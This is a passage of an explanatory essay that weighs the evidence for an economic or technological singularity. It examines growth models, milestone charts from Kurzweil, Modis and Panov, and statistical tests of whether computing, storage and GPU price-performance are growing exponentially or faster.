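Much of the fall may be an artefact of missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, later papers cannot appear to cite its sources, so the paper scores 1, the maximum, if it is cited at all. Such gaps are more common in older records. If 40 per cent of the papers from one year had no recorded references and all the others scored zero, the average would be 0.40. If better record-keeping cut that share to 4 per cent, the average would drop to 0.04 without any change in science. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues reported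 that such records account for most of the decline. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a statistically significant decline remains after removing them. The size of that decline is still disputed, so their original study no longer adds much to the evidence on research productivity.

### Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion

Thorstad uses the same evidence against the singularity claim. He is willing to assume that machines may approach human intelligence, and questions only the growth that is supposed to follow. The philosopher David Chalmers, for instance, discusses a machine as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Intelligence would have to keep growing extremely fast over many orders of magnitude to reach that level. Thorstad thinks this is initially so unlikely that only very strong evidence could make it credible. He notes that hyperbolic population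 growth ended, and cites the physicist Theodore Modis on the risk that fast growth will flatten into a logistic curve.

A defender could answer that growth accelerated with farming and again with industry, so another acceleration is not so outlandish. That history makes a faster economy more believable, but it is much weaker evidence for Chalmers's machine, since the earlier accelerations took centuries and never came close to the growth rates that an intelligence explosion would need.

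Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. Machines that try to improve themselves would face the same difficulty, but they could also multiply the number of researchers, because people can copy a program far more quickly than they can train a scientist. The analogy doesn't show whether the extra researchers would make up for the growing difficulty, because that depends on the size of each effect.

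His other objections concern limits. Speeding up most of a process doesn't help much if one slow step remains. Chips also need energy, and their parts cannot shrink below the size of atoms. Finally, intelligence may rise far more slowly than computing power. Fifty years of doubling every two years makes computers about 33 million times more powerful, but few people would say that their intelligence grew by the same factor.

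One can reply that slow steps and physical limits show where growth stops but not how soon. Intelligence also has no agreed unit, so a modest gain on one scale may be a huge gain on another, and a slightly more capable machine might solve problems that no number of weaker ones could. But the lack of a unit is just as much a problem for those who predict that intelligence will grow a thousandfold. The objections are strong against the kind of singularity Chalmers describes. Thorstad himself separates that idea from weaker economic claims, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously.

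### How output can accelerate while research gets harder

The best reply to the pessimists is that output can accelerate even if research is becoming less productive, as their evidence suggests, as long as people use the extra output to expand research fast enough.

Let Y be output, A technology, and X everything else that production needs, such as workers, machines and skills. Suppose

Y = A · X.

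As in Roodman's four-input economy, doubling everything quadruples output, which economists call increasing returns. People reinvest a fixed share of output in X, and a fixed share of X goes into research. As in Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy, d is about 3, so each doubling of technology makes research eight times less productive. With suitable starting values, the two growth rates are

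growth rate of X = 2% · A

growth rate of A = 0.5% · X / A³.

If A and X both start at 1, X stays equal to A⁴ and the economy develops as follows.

| Year | Technology (A) | Researchers and other inputs (X) | Output (Y) | Research productivity | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 1/8 | 5% |
| 150 | 4 | 256 | 1,024 | 1/64 | 10% |

Falling research productivity does not prove that growth will slow. In one hypothetical example, each doubling of technology makes research 8 times harder but comes with 16 times as many researchers. After two doublings, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 64, yet output grows four times as fast as at the start. Output becomes infinite in year 200 of this example.

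Roodman makes this point with a fuller model, which includes an exponent for how the return on research spending changes as technology advances. At −3, each doubling of technology cuts the return by a factor of 8; at −9, by a factor of 512. With his illustrative numbers, which include a small role for fixed natural resources, output must either take off or collapse if the exponent is above −9. He estimates from Bloom and colleagues' data that it is about −3, well within that range.

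But X includes people. In the table it grows by 2 per cent a year at first and by 8 per cent after 150 years, so the number of workers would have to grow just as fast. Roodman's model also assumes that more output leads to more people, but real populations stopped following this pattern in the 1960s. If we hold population fixed and keep his other numbers, the threshold moves from −9 to about −1.6. An exponent of −3 is then below the threshold, so growth fades.

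So both sides can accept that ideas are getting harder to find. They disagree about whether an economy can produce a substitute for additional people. The obvious candidate is machines that carry out research, including research on AI itself.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, looked for signs of an economic singularity in his 2021 paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He defines it as a sharp acceleration of economic growth, which doesn't require superintelligent machines. He asked whether cheap information technology could come to dominate either what people buy or how firms produce it.

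The demand-side test is whether fast-growing information industries take a growing share of spending. If they do, total output speeds up, as it did when industry overtook farming in Hanson's account. Their share rises only if buyers respond to a 1 per cent fall in price by buying over 1 per cent more. Otherwise buyers spend the savings on haircuts, housing and health care, and these slower-growing industries make up a growing share of the economy. Nordhaus found that industries with fast-falling prices generally did not gain a larger share of spending, so the economy failed this test.

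On the supply side, he asked whether firms can easily replace workers with computers and software. If they can, capital can keep expanding even though labour cannot, and growth speeds up. Capital's share of income should then rise towards 100 per cent, and information technology should make up a growing share of the capital stock. Productivity and wages should both grow at a rising rate. Wages would do so even as labour's share of income shrank, because the few tasks left to people would become extremely valuable.

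Nordhaus found two signs of a coming singularity in his data. Capital's share of income was rising, and so was information technology's share of the capital stock. But both were rising so slowly that, by his extrapolation, a singularity was about a century or more away. Productivity and wages were not accelerating, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

The latest US figures update some of Nordhaus's tests for a singularity. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which The Tribune reports is the lowest since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus's theory predicts this shift from labour to capital, but weaker unions or less competition between firms could also cause it. Productivity growth is higher than in the 2010s but has not risen over the past year. After inflation, hourly pay rose by only 1.0 per cent over the year, about half as fast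 as productivity, whereas a singularity should make wages soar. The AI boom has strengthened the evidence from the capital-share test but has not yet changed the results of the others.

### What each side should expect by 2036

Bloom and colleagues calculate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years, or increase it by about 70 per cent a decade, to keep growth steady. On the pessimists' view, productivity growth should slip back towards 1.5 per cent a year if research effort rises by less than that. AI should also count as research effort on this view, so if companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automated research without drugs or chips improving any faster, research productivity will have fallen again.

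Those who expect acceleration need stronger evidence than an ordinary good decade. At 1.5 per cent a year, output per hour rises by 16 per cent in ten years, and at 2.2 per cent by 24 per cent. If the growth rate climbed steadily from 2 to 5 per cent over the decade, output per hour would rise by about 42 per cent, a difference too large for any revision of the statistics to remove. They should also expect labour's share of income to keep falling, and technology to improve faster in fields where the number of human researchers has stopped growing. Research productivity, or progress per dollar spent, could keep falling even if they are right, as in the numerical example.

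After 1996, productivity growth rose to roughly 3 per cent for about eight years and then faded. Another boom like that would support Gordon's argument.

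## Whether the choice of events and trends creates the acceleration

Statistical agencies publish productivity figures whether growth speeds up or slows down, but nobody keeps a comparable record of great events. A chart that runs from the first cells to the Internet therefore depends on what its author includes. The best-known example is Kurzweil's *Countdown to Singularity*, from his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Critics say that the choice of events alone produces the acceleration, and that a similar chart made in any century would have shown an imminent singularity.

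### How the chart works

Each point on the chart stands for an event. Its horizontal position shows how many years ago the event happened, and its vertical position shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. If a list puts agriculture 11,000 years ago and writing 4,900 years ago as consecutive events, the point for agriculture sits at 11,000 across and 6,100 up. Kurzweil's points lie close to a straight line that runs down towards the present, as the gaps shrink from billions of years to decades.

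Along the line, an event ten times as old is followed by a gap about ten times as long, so each gap is roughly a fixed fraction of the age of the event before it. Kurzweil calls this pattern exponential, but Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, points out that it is hyperbolic.

An author's habits can produce the same line. Suppose someone likes to list events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The table shows which dates this person would pick in 1800 and in 2000.

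| Age of event | Gap to next event | List made in 1800 | List made in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 500 years | 800 | 1000 |
| 500 years | 250 years | 1300 | 1500 |
| 250 years | 125 years | 1550 | 1750 |
| 125 years | | 1675 | 1875 |

The gaps between events halve in both lists. If they kept halving, the remaining gaps would add up to 125 years, so events would become infinitely frequent in 1800 in the first list and in 2000 in the second.

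The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) gives a reason authors might do this unintentionally. To cover billions of years and still include recent events, they need a timeline that zooms in towards the present, usually one with evenly spaced marks at 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago, and so on. If an author spreads events evenly along it, and t₁ and t₂ are the ages of two neighbouring events, then log t₂ − log t₁ is constant. So t₂/t₁ and (t₂ − t₁)/t₁ are also constant, which means that the gap between neighbouring events is proportional to their age. The post adds that population growth may explain part of the pattern over the last two thousand years.

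This algebra shows that selection could produce the whole chart. It does not show that selection did.

### Franklin's chart and Kurzweil's replies

The technology writer Kevin Kelly takes the argument further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium. He writes that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have shown the singularity happening then.

Whether Franklin would have seen a straight line to his own time depends on which events he would have chosen. Suppose that milestones follow a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029, with each gap about half of the time remaining until then. In 1800, 229 years remained, so the gaps would still have been more than a century long. On a chart that counted back from 1800, the points would have followed the line through the distant past and then levelled off. Franklin would have seen a straight line only if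 he had added eighteenth-century events that later authors leave out. Kelly assumes he would have added them, which is plausible but needs evidence.

In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. He extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a plot with two logarithmic axes, because a logarithmic axis of past time cannot show future dates. He said the chart showed only that change had accelerated in the past, and that forecasts need an ordinary time axis, such as the one on his chart of how quickly people adopted the telephone, television and mobile phones.

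He is right about the axis, but his answer means that the chart, although called a countdown, cannot support any date. It also doesn't settle whether the past acceleration is real, which is what the choice of events puts in doubt.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had asked earlier whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck". In *Postscript Re*, Lanier (2000) observes that a pessimist could list Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. He also lists moral advances: 1776, the American Civil War, votes for women, civil rights, the anti-war movement, women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights. These events all happened, and they get closer together towards about 1969. Lanier was nine then, and he remembers people feeling that social change was heading for a climax, which did not come.

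Kurzweil has two further defences. First, he argues that many authors' lists show the same pattern, and he plotted 15 of them together. Second, in a reply printed with Modis's chapter in a 2012 book on the singularity, he says that his thesis concerns the price, performance and capacity of information technologies, which he can measure without choosing any milestones. The second defence is stronger, but if he relies on it, the milestone chart adds nothing to his case.

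### Fifteen lists and one compiler

The lists came from Theodore Modis, a physicist who draws the opposite conclusion from them. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he gathered 302 dates from 13 lists, including Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", timelines from the American Museum of Natural History and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and a list that the Nobel prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer made for him. He combined the lists into 28 standard milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet.

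The thirteen lists cover different periods, vary in quality, and are not fully independent. Boyer supplied events without dates, so Modis added the dates himself, and he also compiled the thirteenth list. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) says that the other lists heavily influenced both, and that one source was a class assignment a biology professor had posted online.

Sagan's list shows how a format can create a pattern. His calendar squeezes the history of the universe into one year, so a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. Sagan lists about one event per day between 570 million and 41 million years ago, and about one per second over the last 4,800 years. The pace of events doesn't increase within either period. It appears to increase only where the calendar switches to a finer unit, and Modis himself suspected that the calendar format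 influenced which events Sagan chose.

The way he merged the lists may add to the problem. He sorted the 302 dates into time slots that get longer further back, and chose the slots so that each held one cluster. Slots that lengthen this way tend to produce milestones that are evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline, even from dates with little pattern.

The most recent points matter most because they show whether the acceleration is continuing, but they are also the weakest. Of the 12 lists by other people, only Sagan's covers any of the twentieth century, and Modis made his own list partly to fill this gap. Whether the 13 lists show that change is still accelerating therefore depends mostly on Modis's judgement.

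### Two forecasts from the same milestones

Modis wanted to measure complexity, which has no agreed unit. He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one:

importance = added complexity × years to next milestone.

If all the milestones are equally important, the complexity each adds is inversely proportional to the gap after it. So his graph of complexity is Kurzweil's graph of gaps turned upside down, with no separate measurement of complexity.

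He then fitted two curves to added complexity, using each milestone's number, from 1 to 28, in place of its date. On the exponential curve, each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the last, so each gap is less than half as long as the one before. In calendar years this is hyperbolic growth, with all future milestones arriving within 26 years. The second curve is the bell-shaped curve of a logistic process's yearly gains. It peaked around 1990, after which milestones should come further apart.

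The logistic curve fitted slightly better, but not by enough to rule out the exponential. Modis also preferred it because infinitely many milestones by the 2020s would be absurd. But the logistic curve is symmetrical, which has the strange implication that if complexity peaked around 1990, the universe must be about halfway through its life.

The two curves gave different dates for the next milestones, so they could be tested. According to the 2012 chapter, the dates were 2009, 2015 and 2018 on the exponential, and 2033 and 2078 on the logistic. In an update twenty years after the first article, Modis reported that none of the exponential's three milestones, which he now dated to 2008, 2015 and 2018, had appeared. He expected the next milestone around 2033 and thought it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

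Modis's test is better than most work on milestones because he published the dates in advance and later checked them. But he also judged the results himself. Someone who believed in acceleration could nominate the smartphone for 2008 and advances in machine learning for 2015, and there is no rule for deciding whether these are as important as the transistor. Modis recalls a woman telling him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember it in a thousand years.

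His later work shows how much depends on such decisions. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) reduces the list to 14 human milestones, from fire to AI, and expects the next in 2050–2052. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) dates the AI milestone to 2023 and groups it with big data and social media. The logistic curve had predicted this milestone for 2033, so it came ten years early. He had expected it to include bioengineering and nanotechnology, which he now assigns to the milestone around 2050.

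Modis sees signs in the new list that the acceleration is fading. Yet by the list's dates, the last five gaps are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The newest gap is the shortest, so the slowdown appears only in the future part of the curve. He supports the bell shape by analogy with cream and coffee, which are simple to describe before and after mixing and complicated only in between. That may be a reason to expect complexity to peak at some point, but it is no basis for predicting when.

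### What a near-perfect fit proves

Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, made a similar list in the early 2000s. It has 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Korotayev fitted the same kind of hyperbola to Panov's list and to the version of Modis's that Kurzweil used. If y is the number of milestones per year and t is the date, the results are

y = 2.05 / (2029 − t) for the Modis list, and

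y = 1.89 / (2027 − t)^1.01 for Panov's.

In both cases R², the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, is about 0.999, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

Korotayev says he had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov had chosen, described and dated their milestones, but the fits changed his mind. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, and neither knew of the other's list. They had no sources in common, and only one milestone has more or less the same name and date in both lists. He argues that if the lists were arbitrary, they should not lead to almost the same equation.

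The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the gaps range from 45 years to 6 billion, and almost any steady trend over such a range gives a very high R². In the Modis list, the gap between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens* is about one and a half times as long as the curve predicts, yet this hardly affects the result. A made-up list of 26 gaps, each chosen at random between a quarter and three-quarters of the time remaining, would cover about the same span and typically have an R² of about 0.997.

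The date of the singularity is even less certain. Fixing it at 2005 or 2050 and refitting the curve to the Modis list still gives an R² of about 0.999, because changing the date by a few decades affects only the last few points. Panov's method put the singularity in 2004, whereas Korotayev's puts it in 2027 from nearly the same data.

The two lists could share a bias toward recent events even though they were compiled independently. Two scientists who each try to cover billions of years in 20 or 30 events, and who both finish their lists soon after 2000, are likely to produce similar curves. Using different sources protects against copying, but not against a tendency to remember more of the recent past. Modis concedes in the 2012 chapter that the fading of old events from collective memory "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern".

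Korotayev does not expect a take-off either. Taken literally, his formula for the Modis list requires new milestones in about 2011, 2020 and 2024, and then infinitely many more before 2029. He interprets 2029 as a turning point after which evolution slows down, and thinks the slowing began decades earlier, as it did with population. He notes that von Foerster's population curve gives almost the same date, but warns that this is largely coincidence.

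### Does the date move with the author?

Lists compiled decades apart should give the same singularity date if the date is real, but later lists should give later dates if it comes from recency bias. Deleting the newest events from a modern list is not an equivalent test, because the list's author also chose the older events from the standpoint of the present. In the example above, the list made in 2000 still gives a date of 2000 without its last entry.

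Lists from very different times are hard to find. Henry Adams made a similar forecast in 1909, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*. He divided history into phases, each lasting the square root of the previous one in years, and concluded that thought would reach its limit in 1921, twelve years after he wrote. Panov's own date was about a year after he presented his work, and Korotayev's fits to the two lists give dates about 25 years after the lists were compiled. The later forecasts give later dates, as we would expect from recency bias, but the comparison is weak because Adams used his own arithmetic and only a few phases.

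François Meyer's *L'accélération évolutive* (1947) offers a better test of recency bias, because it described an acceleration of evolution more than fifty years before Modis and Panov did. If Meyer's data, fitted by Korotayev's method, also gave a singularity date in the 2020s, recency bias would be a poor explanation. A date in the 1950s or 1960s would strongly support that explanation.

Comparing lists from the same period shows how much the choice of events matters. Richard Coren compiled 13 "critical transitions in evolution", and Modis found that a logistic curve fitted them very well, with its midpoint around 1860. The midpoint from Modis's own list was 1990. He called the agreement exceptionally good, though he thought it was partly luck. The 130-year difference is tiny compared with the age of the universe, but large enough to move the fastest change from the time of the steam engine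 to that of the Internet.

Recency bias cannot explain von Foerster's date, which came from population estimates and lay 66 years ahead, but population soon left his curve.

Human technology has clearly changed faster in recent millennia than in the Old Stone Age, so selection does not explain everything in the milestone charts. Archaeologists have studied the distant past closely and found that early humans made much the same stone hand axes for hundreds of thousands of years. The shortage of inventions from that time is therefore not just a result of our forgetting them. The milestone lists add little to this evidence, and they provide no reliable date for a singularity.

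### Selection in measured trends

Using measured quantities such as prices and speeds avoids arguments about what counts as a milestone, but someone still has to choose which quantities to plot. Suppose the improvement rates of 100 technologies rise or fall at random from one decade to the next. Over three changes, about 12 technologies will speed up every time. An author who writes only about those 12 can describe each one accurately and still give a false picture of technology as a whole.

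Fashion has the same effect. In 1969, a chart of top speeds from the steam train to the moon rocket would have looked like excellent evidence for acceleration. A comment in the forum discussion *Review of Kurzweil the Singularity Is Near* notes that the fast exponential rise in aerospace speeds ended once people reached space. An author today would be more likely to choose computing. AI researchers also replace tests that their models have mastered, which hides the flat end of each curve.

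A record series keeps only the best performance up to each date, so it cannot fall and hides any decline. Concorde's fastest crossing of the Atlantic is still the record for an airliner, although passengers can no longer travel that fast. Records also reflect growing effort as well as better technology, so they can rise when typical performance does not. If designs vary in quality at random and never get better on average, but engineers try twice as many each decade, each decade has a slightly better than even chance of setting a new record.

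Authors who choose a break date after looking at the data are more likely to find a change in growth that isn't there. Suppose an author tests 15 different years for a change in a series that grows at a constant rate apart from random noise. If each test had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 54 per cent. Real tests on one series overlap, which lowers the figure, but it stays well above 5 per cent. Statisticians can correct for the search if they know how many dates the author tried.

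The interval between measurements can also create an apparent acceleration, and this effect is easier to overlook. Suppose that a population grows by 1 per cent a year for 90 years, then loses 55 per cent of its people to famine and disease over the next ten. It ends the century only about 10 per cent larger. Measurements over a good decade show growth of 1 per cent a year, while estimates taken a century apart show about 0.1 per cent. Recent data usually come at short intervals and ancient data at long ones, so a chart that combines them can show a tenfold acceleration even if the underlying pattern of growth and collapse has stayed the same.

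The geologist Peter Sadler found this effect in 1981 in rates of sediment buildup, which are lower when measured over longer periods. In 1983, Philip Gingerich reported the same effect in the evolution of animals' bodies. The archaeologist Charles Perreault extended the work to human technology in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012) and concluded that the effect explains why cultural change appears faster in recent periods. Even after allowing for it, he found that culture evolves faster than biology.

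The effect is strongest where growth alternates with decline, as it did in early populations. It matters much less for something that improves every year, such as the price of computing, because steady growth gives the same rate over any interval. The effect is therefore a bigger problem for arguments that start in prehistory than for Kurzweil's data on computers.

### Questions to ask of a new chart

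- **Who chose the events or series, and by what rule?** A list that someone made for another purpose is better evidence than one made to show acceleration.
- **Is there a similar list from decades earlier?** Fit both in the same way and see whether the date of infinity moves.
- **How far can that date move before the fit gets noticeably worse?** If the answer is several decades, ignore the date, however high the R².
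- **What happened to the technologies that are missing?** Look for ones that stalled, got dearer or dropped out of the data.
- **Does the chart show records or typical performance?** If it shows records, find out whether the number of attempts also grew.
- **Do old and new growth rates cover intervals of the same length?** If not, average the recent figures over longer periods before comparing them.
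- **Did the author name the break date before seeing the data?** If not, wait for new data or look for the same break in a separate series.
- **What should happen in the next five years, and who will decide whether it has?** A forecast of prices or speeds is easier to check than a forecast of "milestones".

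## How to tell exponential from faster growth in computing, storage and communication

Computing has more than a century of recorded prices and speeds, which are easier to check than milestones. The computer scientist Jim Gray (1999) reduced that record to three growth rates in his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* He multiplied a machine's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, then divided by the price of the system. The result doubled every seven years between 1890 and 1960, before transistors took over. It doubled every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year from 1985, when chips held many thousands of transistors.

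The last rate may be too high for hardware alone. Elsewhere in the lecture, Gray attributes the yearly doubling since 1985 to annual improvements of 60 per cent in hardware and 40 per cent in software. At 60 per cent a year, hardware doubles about every 18 months. That is still faster than doubling every 2.3 years, so his figures show acceleration with or without the software improvements.

### One straight line through 109 years

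If growth had been steadily exponential, a straight line on a logarithmic axis would connect Gray's first and last levels. His rates add up to about 36 doublings between 1890 and 1999, or one every three years on average. In his table, the rate changes in 1955 and 1985.

| Year | Doublings since 1890, by Gray's rates | Doublings on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 0 | 0 |
| 1955 | 9.3 | 21.7 |
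| 1985 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| 1999 | 36.3 | 36.3 |

The line puts the computers of 1955 about 12 doublings too high, which makes them more than 5,000 times better value than they were.

A statistician would instead choose the line with the smallest squared errors. With one reading a year, that line has an R² of about 0.88, which suggests a good fit. But the readings lie above it until about 1921, below it until about 1982, and above it again afterwards. If the line had the right shape, each reading would fall above or below it like the toss of a coin, and a run of about 60 readings below it would be extremely unlikely. Real data scatter more than Gray's rounded rates do, but errors that run high, then low, then high again are the usual sign of a straight line fitted to data that curve upward.

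Such runs can also appear when the straight line is correct, because an error in one year often carries over to the next, which statisticians call autocorrelation. If a firm builds an exceptionally good machine, its next few models will probably be exceptional too, so a run of high readings may reflect one piece of luck. If each year's error has a correlation of 0.9 with the next year's, a hundred yearly readings estimate an average only about as precisely as five independent ones. A fair test has to allow for this before it rejects the straight line.

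### Six series of records

J. Doyne Farmer and three co-authors ran such a test in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy et al., 2011). They used six series that Christopher Magee and Heebyung Koh had published in 2006, two each for storage, communication and computing. One series in each pair tracks performance, measured as bits stored in a given volume, bits sent per second through a cable, or instructions carried out per second. The other tracks what a dollar buys, after inflation. The technologies range from punched cards to optical discs, from single wires to optical fibre, and from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century.

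The series contain only records, meaning the best machine of each period, because old data are full of gaps and an average would require a fair sample of all machines. However, records can rise through greater effort alone.

Instead of choosing between an exponential and a hyperbola in advance, the researchers fitted a family of curves that includes both:

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ).

Here y is performance, t is the date, α and β set the level and the pace, and λ sets the shape. At λ = 1, y rises by the same amount every year. As λ approaches 0, the formula turns into the exponential e^(α + βt). When λ is below 0, the curve is a hyperbola, and −λ is the scale effect B. The family is named after the statisticians George Box and David Cox, who used the same formula to transform data. It is useful because estimating λ, with a margin of error, is enough to tell whether growth was slower than exponential,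 exponential or faster.

On a hyperbola of this kind, the doubling time falls by a constant 0.69 × B years each year. If B is 0.1, a doubling time of two years shrinks by about 25 days each year.

To allow for autocorrelation, the researchers modelled the correlation between two errors as e^(−gap/ρ), where the gap is the time between them. If ρ is ten years, errors five years apart have a correlation of 0.61, and errors 20 years apart have a correlation of 0.14. They estimated ρ along with the other parameters.

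λ was below zero by more than its margin of error in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected steady exponential growth and concluded that all six doubling times had been shrinking. This is the most careful statistical evidence for acceleration in information technology.

The evidence is somewhat weaker than six results out of six might suggest. Speed and speed per dollar are related measures of the same technology, so the six series amount to something closer to three separate tests. The 2011 study also considered only errors that fade, so performance drifts back to the curve after a lucky advance. In Farmer and Lafond's later model, as in Roodman's model of world output, a shock raises every later reading. A few lucky decades could then bend a series upward without any change in the underlying rate. A test that allowed for such permanent shocks would reject the exponential less readily.

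The study's appendix suggests how hyperbolic growth might arise. Suppose an invention needs many separate advances, and engineers can finish it only when the last one arrives. The arrival time of the last of many random events usually follows one of three standard distributions. With some further assumptions about cost, these lead to growth that is slower than exponential, exponential, or faster. Faster-than-exponential growth requires a latest possible date by which every advance must have arrived, and performance goes to infinity on that date. The derivation gives no reason to think that this date exists.

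### Why no curve won

Rejecting the single exponential left three candidates: the hyperbola, Kurzweil's double exponential, and two exponentials joined at a break date that the computer picked. Curves with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, can bend to fit almost anything, so a fair comparison has to penalise them. The researchers used the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k · ln n − 2 ln L,

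where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of readings, and L is how probable the curve makes the data that people actually observed. A lower score is better. An extra parameter lowers the score only if it makes the data more than √n times as probable. With 36 readings, one more parameter has to make them over six times as probable, and two more have to make them over 36 times as probable.

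The single exponential had four parameters, two of them for the errors. The hyperbola and the double exponential had five, and the two-piece exponential had six. The two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbola in all six series except cable speed, and the hyperbola scored better than the double exponential in four. Nagy and colleagues considered the differences much too small to rank these three models.

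They also tested directly for a break by comparing how probable the data are with one growth rate and with two, then checking whether chance alone would often produce such a large improvement. Two rates fit significantly better in all six series. But the standard test exaggerates the evidence because it doesn't allow for the computer's search for the best break date. The researchers also objected to forecasting with two-piece curves because, if the rate has changed once, nothing in the model rules out another change.

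Gray's figures show why the hyperbola and the double exponential fit almost equally well. The doubling time was seven years in 1925, 2.3 years in 1970 and one year in 1992, where each date is roughly the middle of the period measured. On a hyperbola, the doubling time should fall by the same amount every decade. It fell by about one year per decade between the first two dates and 0.6 years per decade between the last two. On a double exponential, the doubling time should halve at regular intervals, but it took about 28 years to halve at the first pace and 18 at the second. The figures fall between the two curves, so even a century of data doesn't clearly separate them. Series that cover only a few years, such as AI capability scores, are even less conclusive.

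The dates at which the curves reach infinity were even less certain, because small differences in B shift them by decades. For a technology that now doubles every two years, the curve reaches infinity in 58 years if B is 0.05, but in only 19 if B is 0.15. Nagy and colleagues called the uncertainties in their dates "much too large to enable any meaningful timing".

Three of the same researchers gave the hyperbola more weight in *The singularity as a phase transition* (Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, 2011). They argue that Kurzweil was wrong to dismiss it, because a fitted hyperbola means only that growth must change its character before the date of infinity, as population growth did. That warning is useful, but it applies only if computing was growing hyperbolically. They add that the hyperbola fits better than Kurzweil's curve more often than not. It does so in four of the six series, but by margins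 they considered inconclusive in their own study.

### A single break around the war

In 2007 William Nordhaus studied the history of computing and concluded that there was "a major break in the trend around World War II", when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. According to Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, he converted each machine's speed into standard 32-bit operations. He then spread its cost over 2,000 working hours a year, assuming 10 per cent a year for interest and 10 per cent for depreciation.

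Nordhaus's account is the computing version of Hanson's growth modes. If he is right, computing accelerated once, and its doubling time should have stayed roughly constant after electronic computers were established, rather than getting shorter each decade. Nagy and colleagues knew of his result but declined to interpret the break dates in their own data as technological revolutions.

Postwar data don't fit either account neatly. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found that growth in instructions per dollar slowed in the 1970s and 1980s and then sped up again. At the latest rate they measured, computing per dollar grew tenfold every 3.5 years, doubling about once a year. Gray used different machines and found the same fast pace in the 1990s, but no earlier slowdown. A single break cannot explain why growth sped up again decades after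 the war, nor can a steady bend explain why it slowed before that. Adding a break for every change of pace would fit the data, but the resulting curve would only describe past growth.

### Doubling times in this century

Magee and Koh published their data in 2006, so later figures can test the fitted curves, which could not have been adjusted to match them. If growth has remained hyperbolic or double exponential, doubling times should now be well under the one year of the 1990s.

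Coyle and Hampton followed server processors, the chips in the machines that run websites and company databases. They compared scores from standard tests based on real programs with prices from around each chip's release. Between 2000 and 2005, the throughput a dollar bought, meaning the amount of work completed in a given time, doubled every 1.2 years. The doubling time was 2.8 years between 2005 and 2015, and 6.5 years between 2015 and 2022. Single-task speed per dollar improved more slowly, and after 2015 it fell for floating-point arithmetic, which scientific programs use. Their tables print these rates as percentages, but the figures are changes in base-10 logarithms, so "10 per cent" means that the cost halves in three years instead of nearly seven.

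According to the abstract, the slowdown began in the mid-2010s and no earlier. But the paper's estimates for server processors show a larger slowdown after 2005, when the throughput doubling time more than doubled.

Much of the heaviest computing has moved from server processors to graphics processors, or GPUs, which carry out many simple calculations at once. A defender of acceleration would therefore reply that server processors are the old paradigm. Coyle and Hampton tried to include the switch, but they had no data on how much people used each type of chip, so they assumed that GPUs made up 5, 45 or 50 per cent of computing by 2022. After 2015, the amount of computing a dollar bought doubled every 16 years if the share was 5 per cent, and every 3.6 years if it was 50 per cent. Even the faster rate was slightly slower than in the ten years before, so at best the move to GPUs offset much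 of the slowdown in server processors without shortening the doubling time.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest long series on the chips behind the AI boom, covering 102 models released between 2007 and 2025. The speed of each year's best chip in 16-bit arithmetic grew by 69 per cent a year and its price by 23 per cent, so speed per dollar grew by about 37 per cent a year, doubling every 2.2 years. Part of the gain came from lower precision, because the series uses 32-bit speeds for chips released before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware.

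These are also theoretical top speeds. The rate at which the chips can fetch data from memory grew by only 30 per cent a year, so a program that spends most of its time waiting for data has sped up much less than one limited by arithmetic.

Del Sozzo and colleagues fit one constant rate to all 18 years, so their fit cannot show whether progress sped up during that period. They do compare the rate with one estimated by a similar method for an earlier boom, in Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s. Before adjusting for price, the speed of the best AI chips grew slightly more slowly than the speed of those processors.

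Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divided the total computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the money spent on them. It weighted each operation by its number of bits, so a chip gains nothing by performing twice as many operations at half the precision. Performance per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

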